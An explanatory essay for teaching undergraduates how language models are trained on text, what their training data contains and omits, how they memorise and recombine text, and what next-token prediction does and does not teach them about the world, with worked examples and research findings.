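# What language models trained on text do well and badly, and how to explain it to undergraduates

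## What is a language model, and how is one made?

A language model is a computer program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit of text the program reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are built on language models. A model's *weights* (or *parameters*) are billions of numbers that store what it has learned. An automatic procedure called *training* adjusts them until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. Most people say "large language model", though "large" has no fixed cutoff.

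In *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, Jiang (2026) gives the example of a model that, after the words "The cat sat on the", might give "mat" a probability of 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11. All the other tokens in the model's vocabulary share the remaining 0.29. The model produces only this list, which is called a *probability distribution* over next tokens. To get a sentence, other software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

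The model therefore draws "mat" about four times in ten, and the same question can get different answers. Developers can change the odds with a setting called temperature. At the ordinary setting of 1, "mat" is about 2.2 times as likely as "floor". At half that temperature it is about 4.7 times as likely, because halving the temperature squares the ratio. Always choosing the most likely token tends to produce formulaic, repetitive text.

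Programs built on this principle have a very uneven record. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model working through a task on their own, had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up". These equations describe how fluids flow, and whether they can blow up was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

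Models have done less well at reading clocks with hands. In September 2025 Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of 180 clock faces. Five people read the faces correctly 89.1% of the time. The best of eleven models scored 13.3%, and its typical error was an hour, compared with three minutes for the people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives a top score of 50.1%. Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the top score was 66.7% on an expanded run of the test, where people scored 90.7%.

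The claim that AI can't tell the time is therefore out of date, though AI may still misread a clock. When Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) needed many clocks read for *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, they chose two leading models because of their ClockBench scores. They also used a specialised clock-reading program and three human readers, because general models are unreliable on precise geometry.

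### From a pile of text to a chatbot

Developers begin by collecting text such as web pages, Wikipedia, books and forum discussions. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number. In Jiang's example, "The cat sat on the mat." becomes seven numbers, with the same number for both occurrences of "the". The software splits a rarer word such as "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", so a fixed vocabulary can represent any word. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer to "what comes next?" is simply the next token. By contrast, a program that looks for tumours in X-rays typically needs a person to have marked which images show one. Because the text needs no labels, the collection can grow to trillions of tokens.

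The next step is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token throughout the collected text. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains it with a nursery rhyme. Given only "Mary", the model outputs probabilities for what comes next. The training software compares these with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the weights so that "had" becomes a little more probable in that position. It then does the same with "Mary had", and so on. A number called the *loss* measures how bad each prediction was. The weights start out random, and pretraining takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. CSET gives the example of asking for a short program to convert temperatures. If the prompt is "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit", the likely continuation is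 the program. But if the prompt is a polite request, "Please write…", a base model may well produce nothing useful, because many things besides an answer can follow a request on the internet.

*Post-training* turns the base model into one that answers requests. Developers show the model curated pairs of instructions and good responses, and adjust the weights to make such responses more probable. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the weights shift towards the answers that scored well. The scores may come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. The curated examples and the reinforcement learning both change the same weights that pretraining set, so there is no separate layer to remove. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses this point because many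 people picture post-training as a removable politeness filter over a neutral machine. The base model was never neutral, since it had already absorbed the slant of its training text.

Finally, a company builds a product around the model. The software in this product that surrounds the model, called the *harness*, puts standing instructions at the top of every conversation, supplies documents, keeps notes, and may block some questions or answers. It also gives the model tools. When the model outputs text in an agreed format, the harness treats it as a command (to run a search or some code, for example), carries it out, and adds the result to the model's input. The model still only continues text, but this loop lets it act as an agent that can search, calculate, make bookings and correct errors.

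### What "statistical" means

People often call language models statistical, meaning that they are fitted to data and no one writes their rules by hand. For older language software, a linguist or programmer would write a rule such as "if the tense is past, use 'sat' and not 'sit'", then spend years on the exceptions. A language model has no line of code about "sat", only weights that make the word probable where it tended to appear in the training text.

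Jiang has students watch this happen in a toy model that has 10,688 weights and works one character at a time. Its training text is 28 lines, repeated. After about 300 rounds of adjustment, it writes "aurora trains models", but also the ungrammatical "aurora trains weighs context". It was given no rules for spelling or grammar, yet it spells correctly and, at this size, has learned some grammar. Real models are trained with the same loop, though the data and scale are very different.

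Clocks give a clearer example of the training data's influence. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that on *MeasureBench*, a test of how well models read measuring instruments, many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever time the clock shows. The likely reason is that clocks in advertisements and product listings usually show ten past ten, for looks. This is an inference, since nobody checked the training pictures. Two of the models also gave suspiciously many multiples of ten on instruments generally.

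Programs that do the reverse, drawing pictures from descriptions, give this some support. Güzelant and colleagues asked four of them for clocks at particular times. Both hands were within six degrees of the right place, which for the minute hand is a single minute, in fewer than 1% of the results. The programs tended to draw 10:10 instead. According to *It's Always 10:10* (2026), rewording the request only weakens this habit, while supplying a reference image overcomes it. Güzelant and colleagues also retrained one program on artificial clocks covering all twelve hours, with the angles of the hands fed in directly. It then got 63–78% right, depending on who or what was reading the clocks. Because the program learned the habit from data, removing it requires more training, whereas a written rule to draw 10:10 could simply be deleted.

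### The model and the product

Many confusions about AI come from using one name for both a model and a product. The *model* is the weights, plus the arithmetic that turns a text into a probability distribution. The *product*, such as ChatGPT, is the model and everything built around it.

If someone asks a bare model how to submit a job to Aurora, Argonne's supercomputer, it may fluently produce commands for the wrong scheduling system. Argonne's assistant, AskALCF, also uses a language model, but its harness first fetches the relevant pages of the user guide, or queries the machine's live status, and adds what it finds to the model's input. Lin cites a measurement of the same effect on questions about current facts, where adding retrieval raised the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by 32.6–49.0% with no change to its weights.

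DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, also shows the difference between a model and a product built on it. In the company's own app, Lin recounts, filters on the server monitor the conversation and interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. These filters are part of the product, so they don't apply when someone runs the downloaded weights. Yet the downloaded model still refuses some of these questions or answers with the party line, because post-training built that behaviour into the weights. Outside groups have since removed much of it through further training.

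Even the way people work with a product can change a result. In a 2024 randomised trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial using the same cases, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. A claim about how good the AI is at diagnosis therefore needs to specify whether and how doctors worked with it.

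Memory is the topic students most often get wrong, again because one word covers several things. Suppose a student tells a chatbot on Monday that she is writing an essay on the Corn Laws, Britain's nineteenth-century tariffs on imported grain. Three different stores of information are involved.

- What the chatbot can tell her about the Corn Laws without looking anything up comes from the *weights*. They hold a compressed and imperfect residue of the training text, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Nothing she types on Monday alters them.
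- That she is writing an essay is in the *context*, meaning the text now in view: the standing instructions, the conversation so far, any document she has pasted in. The context has a maximum length, the context window, and about a million tokens is now common. Whatever drops out of the window is gone as far as the model is concerned.
- If a fresh conversation on Tuesday opens with a question about her essay, the product saved a note on Monday and the harness has pasted it into the new context. Such notes, along with uploaded files and logs, are *external storage*. They sit in an ordinary database, which the company can inspect, and which the user can delete from if the company allows it.

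Both popular beliefs, that the chatbot learns from every conversation and that it remembers nothing, are wrong in this example. Depending on its data policy, a company may keep its logs and use them to train a later model, so Monday's chat could in principle affect a future model's weights. But that happens months afterwards in a separate training run, not during the conversation. Lin advises asking where the information is stored, who reuses it, and under what policy, instead of asking "does it remember me?"

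### The intuition

We would therefore expect a model trained on text to do best on tasks that look like text, and worse as tasks move away from words. A proof is a string of symbols, and everything that bears on its correctness is on the page. An analog clock shows the time through the angles of its two hands. Safar's ClockBench page, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, suggests a specialist's version of this idea, that reading a clock requires reasoning in visual space rather than text space.

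Current language models are no longer trained on text alone. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models accept photographs, Google's Gemini also accepts sound recordings, and pretraining data increasingly includes images and audio. Post-training scores the model's own attempts, which adds skills that the text did not contain.

Illingworth suggests a rival explanation for the clock results. A clock face has a right answer, and anyone can generate as many labelled examples as they like, so scores climbed once somebody turned the task into a test. On this account, how well models do depends mainly on whether a machine can check the answer, and much less on whether the task involves words. If that is right, models should get better at reading clocks with practice, and may find essays harder. If distance from text matters most, clocks should stay hard however much practice the models get, and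 an essay should be easy. The rise from 13.3% to 66.7% in a year seems to fit Illingworth's explanation better, though it is an overstatement to say that the gap has "shut", since the best model was still 24 points behind ordinary people.

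## What do the models read, and what is missing from it?

Language models are trained mostly on web pages. The leading companies don't publish their training text, but a few research groups do. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, has released the training text for its Olmo 3 models and describes it in *Olmo 3* (2025). The main pretraining collection contains 5.93 trillion tokens.

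| Kind of text | Collected (billion tokens) | Used in training (billion tokens) | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 137 | 409 | 6.9% |
| Web pages that teach mathematics | 34 | 152 | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with their formulas intact | 21 | 51 | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.04% |

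Wikipedia supplies only about one token in 2,400. Code makes up a larger share of the training than of the collection because Ai2 trained on it about three times. The collection has no separate set of published books.

Ai2's figures work out at about 4.5 characters a token. Suppose a word takes six characters, counting the space, and someone reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, or 120,000 words a day.

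- 5.93 trillion tokens × 4.5 ≈ 26.7 trillion characters
- 26.7 trillion characters ÷ 6 ≈ 4.4 trillion words
- 4.4 trillion words ÷ 120,000 a day ≈ 37 million days, or about 100,000 years

Some companies train on much more text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) reports 36 trillion tokens of training data for Qwen3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That is about 600,000 years of reading, though some of the text may be repeated.

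### From the web to a training set

The web pages come from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly downloads a large part of the public web and lets anyone use the copies. Ai2 took 104 of these snapshots, running to the end of 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents. It used simple rules to remove spam, pornography, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols, and pages without English text, which together made up 85% of the documents. Two thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others, so Ai2 kept one of each. It then removed near-copies, such as the same article under two different headers, and cut repeated passages like menus and footers. That left 9.7 billion documents, or about one in 26.

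Next, a program scored every page for quality. It had learned to do this from examples, and the good ones included simple explanations written for laypeople and conversations with chatbots, so a page scores well partly by resembling a helpful answer. To decide how much of each kind of text to use, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them all, and calculated which mixture should give the best scores. The shares in the table therefore reflect the skills Ai2 tested, including mathematics and code, rather than the makeup of the internet.

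Other open collections draw on different sources. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes 15 trillion tokens, all from web pages in 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues allowed only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Their eight terabytes include American books from before 1929, patents going back to 1782, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, and logs of a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system.

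### What the companies disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. For models already on sale by then, the deadline is August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. Companies must name the main public datasets, describe the websites they copied, and state whether they used customers' data or text generated by AI. They don't have to give the exact mixture of data, which the Commission treats as a trade secret. Since August 2026, a company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

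OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours (114 years) each of audio and video. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl. It describes the pages OpenAI's own crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026 only by kind of site, such as patent repositories and government resources. The Commission's notice is ambiguous about naming sites, since the main text calls for a narrative summary, while a footnote calls for the domain names that make up the top 10% by amount of content.

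The size figures don't help much either, since "more than 10 trillion" is the highest of only three categories. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, notes that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion weights, is in the same category as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running assessment from Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but don't have one. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The top grades went to small open projects such as those of the French company Pleias.

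### Text from other models, and pictures and sound

Some training text, which developers call *synthetic data*, is now written by other models. OpenAI generated some of the material for GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with specialised models for subjects, languages and tasks where examples are scarce. To teach a little-used programming language, for instance, a developer could have a model write thousands of exercises with solutions, run the solutions, and keep the exercises whose solutions work. Ai2 saves similar questions and answers for the last 100 billion or so tokens of training, partly because they have an outsized effect on test results. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues left out text generated by models trained on unlicensed material, because nobody has settled whether such text can carry an open licence.

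The training data also includes images, audio and video, although some of the audio and video reaches the model as words. OpenAI's summary describes recordings that the company used partly in the form of transcripts and captions. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues likewise used 470,000 hours of YouTube videos only as transcripts of the speech. When a potter in such a video says "now bring it up like this", the transcript contains only those six words. Much of what people learn by doing, such as how hard to press or when dough feels ready, is hardly put into words.

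### What people leave out

People write to tell each other things, so they skip what the reader already knows. A novelist writes that a woman left the house without adding that she opened the door first. Newspapers cover the plane that crashed and ignore the thousands that landed. As a result, text overrepresents unusual events relative to ordinary ones, which researchers call *reporting bias*. Even a complete record of everything ever written would have this bias.

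An experiment by Kandpal, Lester and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about how much everyday knowledge gets into training text. They trained small, otherwise identical models on different collections of text. The model trained on their openly licensed collection did best on tests of scientific and academic knowledge, but it did significantly worse than models trained on ordinary web text at choosing a sensible way to do a household task or the likely next moment in an everyday scene. They suspect that their collection had too few personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport. If they are right, a lot of common sense does get written down, but informally, for example by people explaining how they fixed a tap. Because the experiment compares two kinds of writing, it can't show how much is never written down.

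Small languages are another gap. Ai2 and Kandpal's group both filtered out non-English text. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's data as multilingual, with "strong English coverage". A company can generate extra text in a language whose speakers write little online, but the next model may then learn the generating model's mistakes.

Private records are mostly missing on purpose. Ai2 removed about 5% of its PDFs to keep such records out, judging each PDF by whether people intend that type of document for the public. Under this rule, a conference paper can stay even though it names its authors and their employers, but a bank statement is removed. OpenAI's crawler is designed not to get past paywalls or passwords. These exclusions leave out most medical notes, company files and private letters, and so much of the written record of how people do their jobs. OpenAI fills part of the gap with archives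 from partner organisations and with examples of office work that it pays experienced professionals to write. It may also use people's conversations with ChatGPT, depending on their settings.

### How often a fact appears

Even when a fact is in the training text, a model may fail to produce it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the relevant training documents for each of thousands of quiz questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough, since a check by hand found only about 60% of such documents useful for the question. Still, BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

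Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who could look at the background text did best on those questions. The researchers also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of a training collection, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse on questions that used to have many relevant documents. This makes it likely that the number of mentions itself matters.

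*NanoKnow* (2026) found the same pattern with better counts, because it used another language model to check that each document really contained the answer. A small open model called nanochat was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in 51 or more documents as when it appeared in one to five.

In 2022, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks too pessimistic about storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that today's leading models have stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but are worse at recalling them when asked. Frequency therefore still matters, and a model that fails to recall a rare fact may make up an answer instead.

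### Copying and recombining

Anthropic says publicly that its models "do not store text like a database", and Lin adds that most of what models write recombines patterns learned from many sources. But models sometimes copy text, and how much they copy depends on what counts as a copy.

Language models can reproduce passages from existing texts, and *The Great Gatsby* is a good example. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a method that gives a model the start of a passage and searches its most likely continuations. The share of passages reproduced ranged from about 1% to about 21%. When the researchers also accepted text with up to five small differences, they found copying that a search for the exact wording missed. For one passage, the search did not find the exact wording, but it found slightly altered versions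 with a combined probability of 86%. Larger models generally copied more. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers extracted two entire novels almost word for word from a commercial model. They tried only fourteen books, so we can't conclude much about books in general.

These researchers were trying to get copies. Models copy less in everyday use, but they still copy some text. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) looked at answers to ordinary requests and found that models reproduce moderately long strings from the internet more often than human writers do. In the most extreme answers, nearly all of the text was already online, often in pieces from several different pages, so an answer can be a new combination of almost entirely copied parts. Duplicates in the training text make copying more likely, which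 is another reason to remove them.

With an open model, anyone can look for the sources. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an answer from an earlier Olmo model with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data. It works in four main steps:

1. Find the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear, word for word, somewhere in the training data.
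2. Keep the most distinctive runs, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. Rank the documents by how well their wording fits the question and the answer together.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds because the index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. When a model wrote that the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the phrase in the training data and showed the pages it came from. In another case, a model correctly solved a mathematics competition problem, and one line of its calculation, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, appeared word for word in the post-training data.

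The match doesn't prove that the model copied that line. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the output, and the line is a standard calculation that many people would write the same way. The lack of a match doesn't prove originality either. Exact matching misses a sentence if even a comma differs, and *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) reports that a search for a whole 140-word paragraph typically finds nothing. In computer code, renaming the variables is enough to hide the source of passages longer than about 15 tokens, according to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026).

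One could describe the training data to a non-specialist like this: "The model learned from trillions of words, mostly from web pages, but also from scientific papers and computer code. Software first removed most of the junk and duplicates. Newer models also learn from pictures, recordings and text written by other models. The model is most reliable on things that many people have written about in public, and less reliable on things that people keep private, do with their hands or find too obvious to mention. It usually puts words together in new ways, but it sometimes repeats a passage almost exactly."

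## What can a model learn by predicting the next piece of text?

Anyone can build a very small language model by hand. The training text could be "the cat sat on the mat, the cat ate the fish, the dog sat on the rug", with each word as a token and the commas ignored. "The" appears six times. "Cat" follows it twice, and "mat", "fish", "dog" and "rug" follow it once each, so after "the" the model gives "cat" a probability of 2/6, or 1/3. Doing the same for the other words completes the model.

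| After this word | Probability of each next word |
|---|---|
| the | cat 1/3; mat, fish, dog and rug 1/6 each |
| cat | sat 1/2; ate 1/2 |
| dog | sat 1 |
| sat | on 1 |
| on, ate, mat, fish | the 1 |

Nothing follows "rug", because the text ends there.

The loss for one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If that word is "cat" and the model gave it a probability of 1/3, the loss is −ln(1/3), about 1.10. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, 4.61 at 0.01, and zero at 1. The loss is therefore high when the model is nearly sure of a wrong word.

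For a longer text, the loss is the average over all the predictions. Its full name is *cross-entropy loss*, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that "log-perplexity" means the same number. In the new sentence "the dog sat on the mat", the five predictions after the first "the" have losses of 1.79, 0, 0, 0 and 1.79, which average 0.72. Raising e to that power gives the *perplexity*, about 2. This means that, on average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely words each time.

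That sentence is not in the pencil model's text, but the model still gives it a probability above zero, because each pair of neighbouring words is in the text. The model fails on "the dog ate the fish" because "ate" never follows "dog" in the text, so its probability is zero and the loss is infinite. People who built models by counting used to avoid this by adding a small amount to every count.

### Why counting isn't enough

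The pencil model looks at only one previous word. Counting what follows longer sequences would give it more context, but the number of possible sequences grows too quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs and about 10^47 possible sequences of ten. Even the 5.93 trillion tokens that Ai2 used for Olmo 3 can contain only a tiny fraction of the sequences of ten, so the table would have no counts for the rest. Counting also treats every word as unrelated to every other, so a thousand sentences about cats don't help the model predict what follows "kitten".

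A *neural network* calculates the probabilities for a context instead of looking them up. It turns each token into a list of numbers, uses its weights to combine these lists through multiplication and addition, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Similar contexts produce similar numbers, so training on "the cat sat on the" also improves the prediction after "the kitten sat on the". Most current language models use a type of network called a *transformer*, whose main operation, *attention*, calculates how much each earlier token should influence the next prediction.

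### One training step

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cat", "dog" and "mat", and an untrained network gives all three a score of 0. Each then has a probability of 1/3. The next word in the training text is "cat", so the loss is 1.10.

1. For each score, the training software works out how the loss would change if the score went up slightly. For the right word, this slope is the probability minus 1, or −0.67. For a wrong word it is just the probability, 0.33.
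2. The software moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss, by some fraction of the slope. With a fraction of a half, the score for "cat" rises to 0.33 and the other two fall to −0.17.
3. The network's probability for "cat" is now 45%, and the loss on this word is 0.79.

A real network can't adjust the scores for each context separately, because it computes them all from the same weights. Instead, the software works backwards through the network's calculations to find the slope for every weight, a procedure called *backpropagation*. It averages the slopes over many passages, to avoid improving the predictions on one at the expense of the others, and then changes all the weights slightly. A passage of 1,001 tokens provides 1,000 predictions to learn from.

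If the network could see only the previous word, the best it could learn from the cat-and-dog text would be the probabilities in the table, which give an average loss of 1.56 on the words after "the". To lower the loss further, it would have to use more of the context. If it could see the previous three words, it could tell "sat on the" from "cat ate the" and rule out "fish" after "sat on the".

### Writing with predictions

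The pencil model can write by the same loop as a large one. Starting from "the", it might produce "the cat ate the rug", which is grammatical and appears nowhere in its text. Always taking the most likely word, which makes large models repetitive, gives "the cat sat on the cat sat on the cat", and so on forever. (After "cat" there is a tie, but "ate" also leads into a loop.)

To apply a temperature, the software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the pencil model's probability for "cat" after "the" goes from 1/3 to 1/2, and each of the other four words drops from 1/6 to 1/8. At a temperature of 2, "cat" gets about 26% and the others about 18% each.

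Many products also ignore the least likely tokens, for example by drawing only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 90%. Each of the remaining tokens is very unlikely, but in a vocabulary of tens of thousands their probabilities add up, and a single bizarre word can ruin a paragraph. The model can't erase a word, so once the software has drawn "rug", every later prediction has to continue a text in which the cat ate the rug. A 500-word answer takes nearly 700 rounds of predicting and drawing a token.

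### What good prediction takes

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon measured how well people predict English. Shannon asked a person to guess a passage one character at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space and guessing each character until it was right. The passage had 102 characters and began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The person got 79 characters right at the first guess, while random guessing would get about 4. Another 8 took two guesses, and only 8 took more than five. The hard characters were mostly at the start of words and syllables. For example, the "r" at the start of "reverse" took 15 guesses and the "v" took 17, but the three letters after the "v" took one each.

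Shannon measured the difficulty of predicting the next character in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If all 27 characters were equally likely, each would take about 4.75 bits. Counting how often each character appears lowers this to 4.03, counting pairs to 3.32, and counting triples to 3.1. People who could see the previous 100 characters needed only 0.6 to 1.3 bits, because readers know more than which letters tend to go together.

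The same kinds of knowledge help to predict the next token:

- *Grammar.* After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word is more likely to be "are" than "is". The pencil method would see only "cabinet" and get this wrong.
- *A fact.* "The capital of Burkina Faso is" continues with "Ouagadougou".
- *A sum.* "Seventeen boxes of twelve pencils hold" continues with "204". The model may never have seen this sentence, so it helps to be able to multiply.
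- *A character's beliefs.* In a story, Sam puts a letter in the drawer and goes out, and Anna moves it to the cupboard. Sam comes back and looks for it in the "drawer". To predict this, a model has to keep track of what Sam believes as well as where the letter is.

These examples show that such knowledge would help, but not that training produces it, since a model might get a low loss from a large collection of shallow tricks. Testing this requires a case where researchers know exactly what process generated the text.

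### Learning the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board, including discs that have changed colour several times. A written record of a game, such as "F5, D6, C3", lists the squares played in order but not the colours of the discs.

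In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million such records of random legal moves. The vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. The researchers didn't give the network the rules, or even the fact that C4 is next to C5. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

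They then looked for the board inside the network by training a second, much smaller network, called a *probe*, to work out from the first network's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the Othello network was untrained, so most of the information came from the Othello network's training and not from the probe. A simpler probe, which could only compute weighted sums of the internal numbers, always got at least 20% wrong. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that a probe of that kind works well on the same network if it labels pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white.

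A probe might still find information that the network never uses. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers partway through the calculation, so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour, and let the network finish. Its predictions then matched the legal moves for the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. The network was evidently using its record of the board to choose moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

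### When the predictions are right and the map is wrong

Choosing legal moves is weaker evidence that a model tracks the board than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random ignores the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal, because columns are rarely full. The researchers therefore used a harder test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both, and if they lead to different positions, it should distinguish them.

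Li and colleagues' network passed when it was trained on random games. A copy trained on real championship games did badly, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced unusual moves on it. This may be partly because it had far fewer games to learn from, about 140,000. Experts also avoid most bad positions, so their games cover less of what can happen on the board.

The same researchers trained models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The models' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, and one model found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from a model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest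 probability, as if the driver had met a detour. The share of journeys it completed properly fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% of the turns replaced it fell to 6%. A model trained on routes that wandered at random completed about half its journeys even with three quarters of the turns replaced.

The large language models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, had similar trouble with small logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fully determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, the models allowed different further clues after one set than after the other more than half the time.

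An experiment with simulated planets shows most clearly that a model can predict well without understanding. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The predicted forces were wrong, and when the researchers looked for a formula that fitted them, they got a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of these formulas depended on a single mass and not on distance.

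The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing about gravity, because he had noticed that planets move in ellipses. The training text didn't require the network to go further. Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbits in 2023, but Vafa and colleagues point out that Lemos's network had Newton's laws of motion built in.

Othello shows how training can stop short of teaching a model the full structure of the board. When the researchers trained their models to draw the board, the drawings often had mistakes, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. The models had kept enough of the board to predict the next move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) suggests that training directly rewards whatever helps with the next token. On this account, the parts of the board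 that don't affect the next move survive as a by-product, because the network will need them for later moves or calculates them with weights that are useful elsewhere.

People disagree about whether this shows understanding. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models, and so have some understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network learned to represent the board and uses it to predict, but argues that calling this a "world model" doesn't show that the network understands. For most purposes, asking what happens when the task changes is more useful. The network trained on random Othello games could handle strange positions, while the taxi model failed when it had to take a detour.

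### What a lower loss says about ability

Until recently, outsiders could not see how well the leading companies' models predict text. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a program to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. A token that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one that it gives a probability of 1/8 takes three.

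The data cover base models, before post-training, on code from OpenAI's own software that the company kept out of the training text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of the values. The table converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, and into the compressed size of a million tokens.

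| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Size of a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 179 kilobytes |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 164 kilobytes |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 137 kilobytes |

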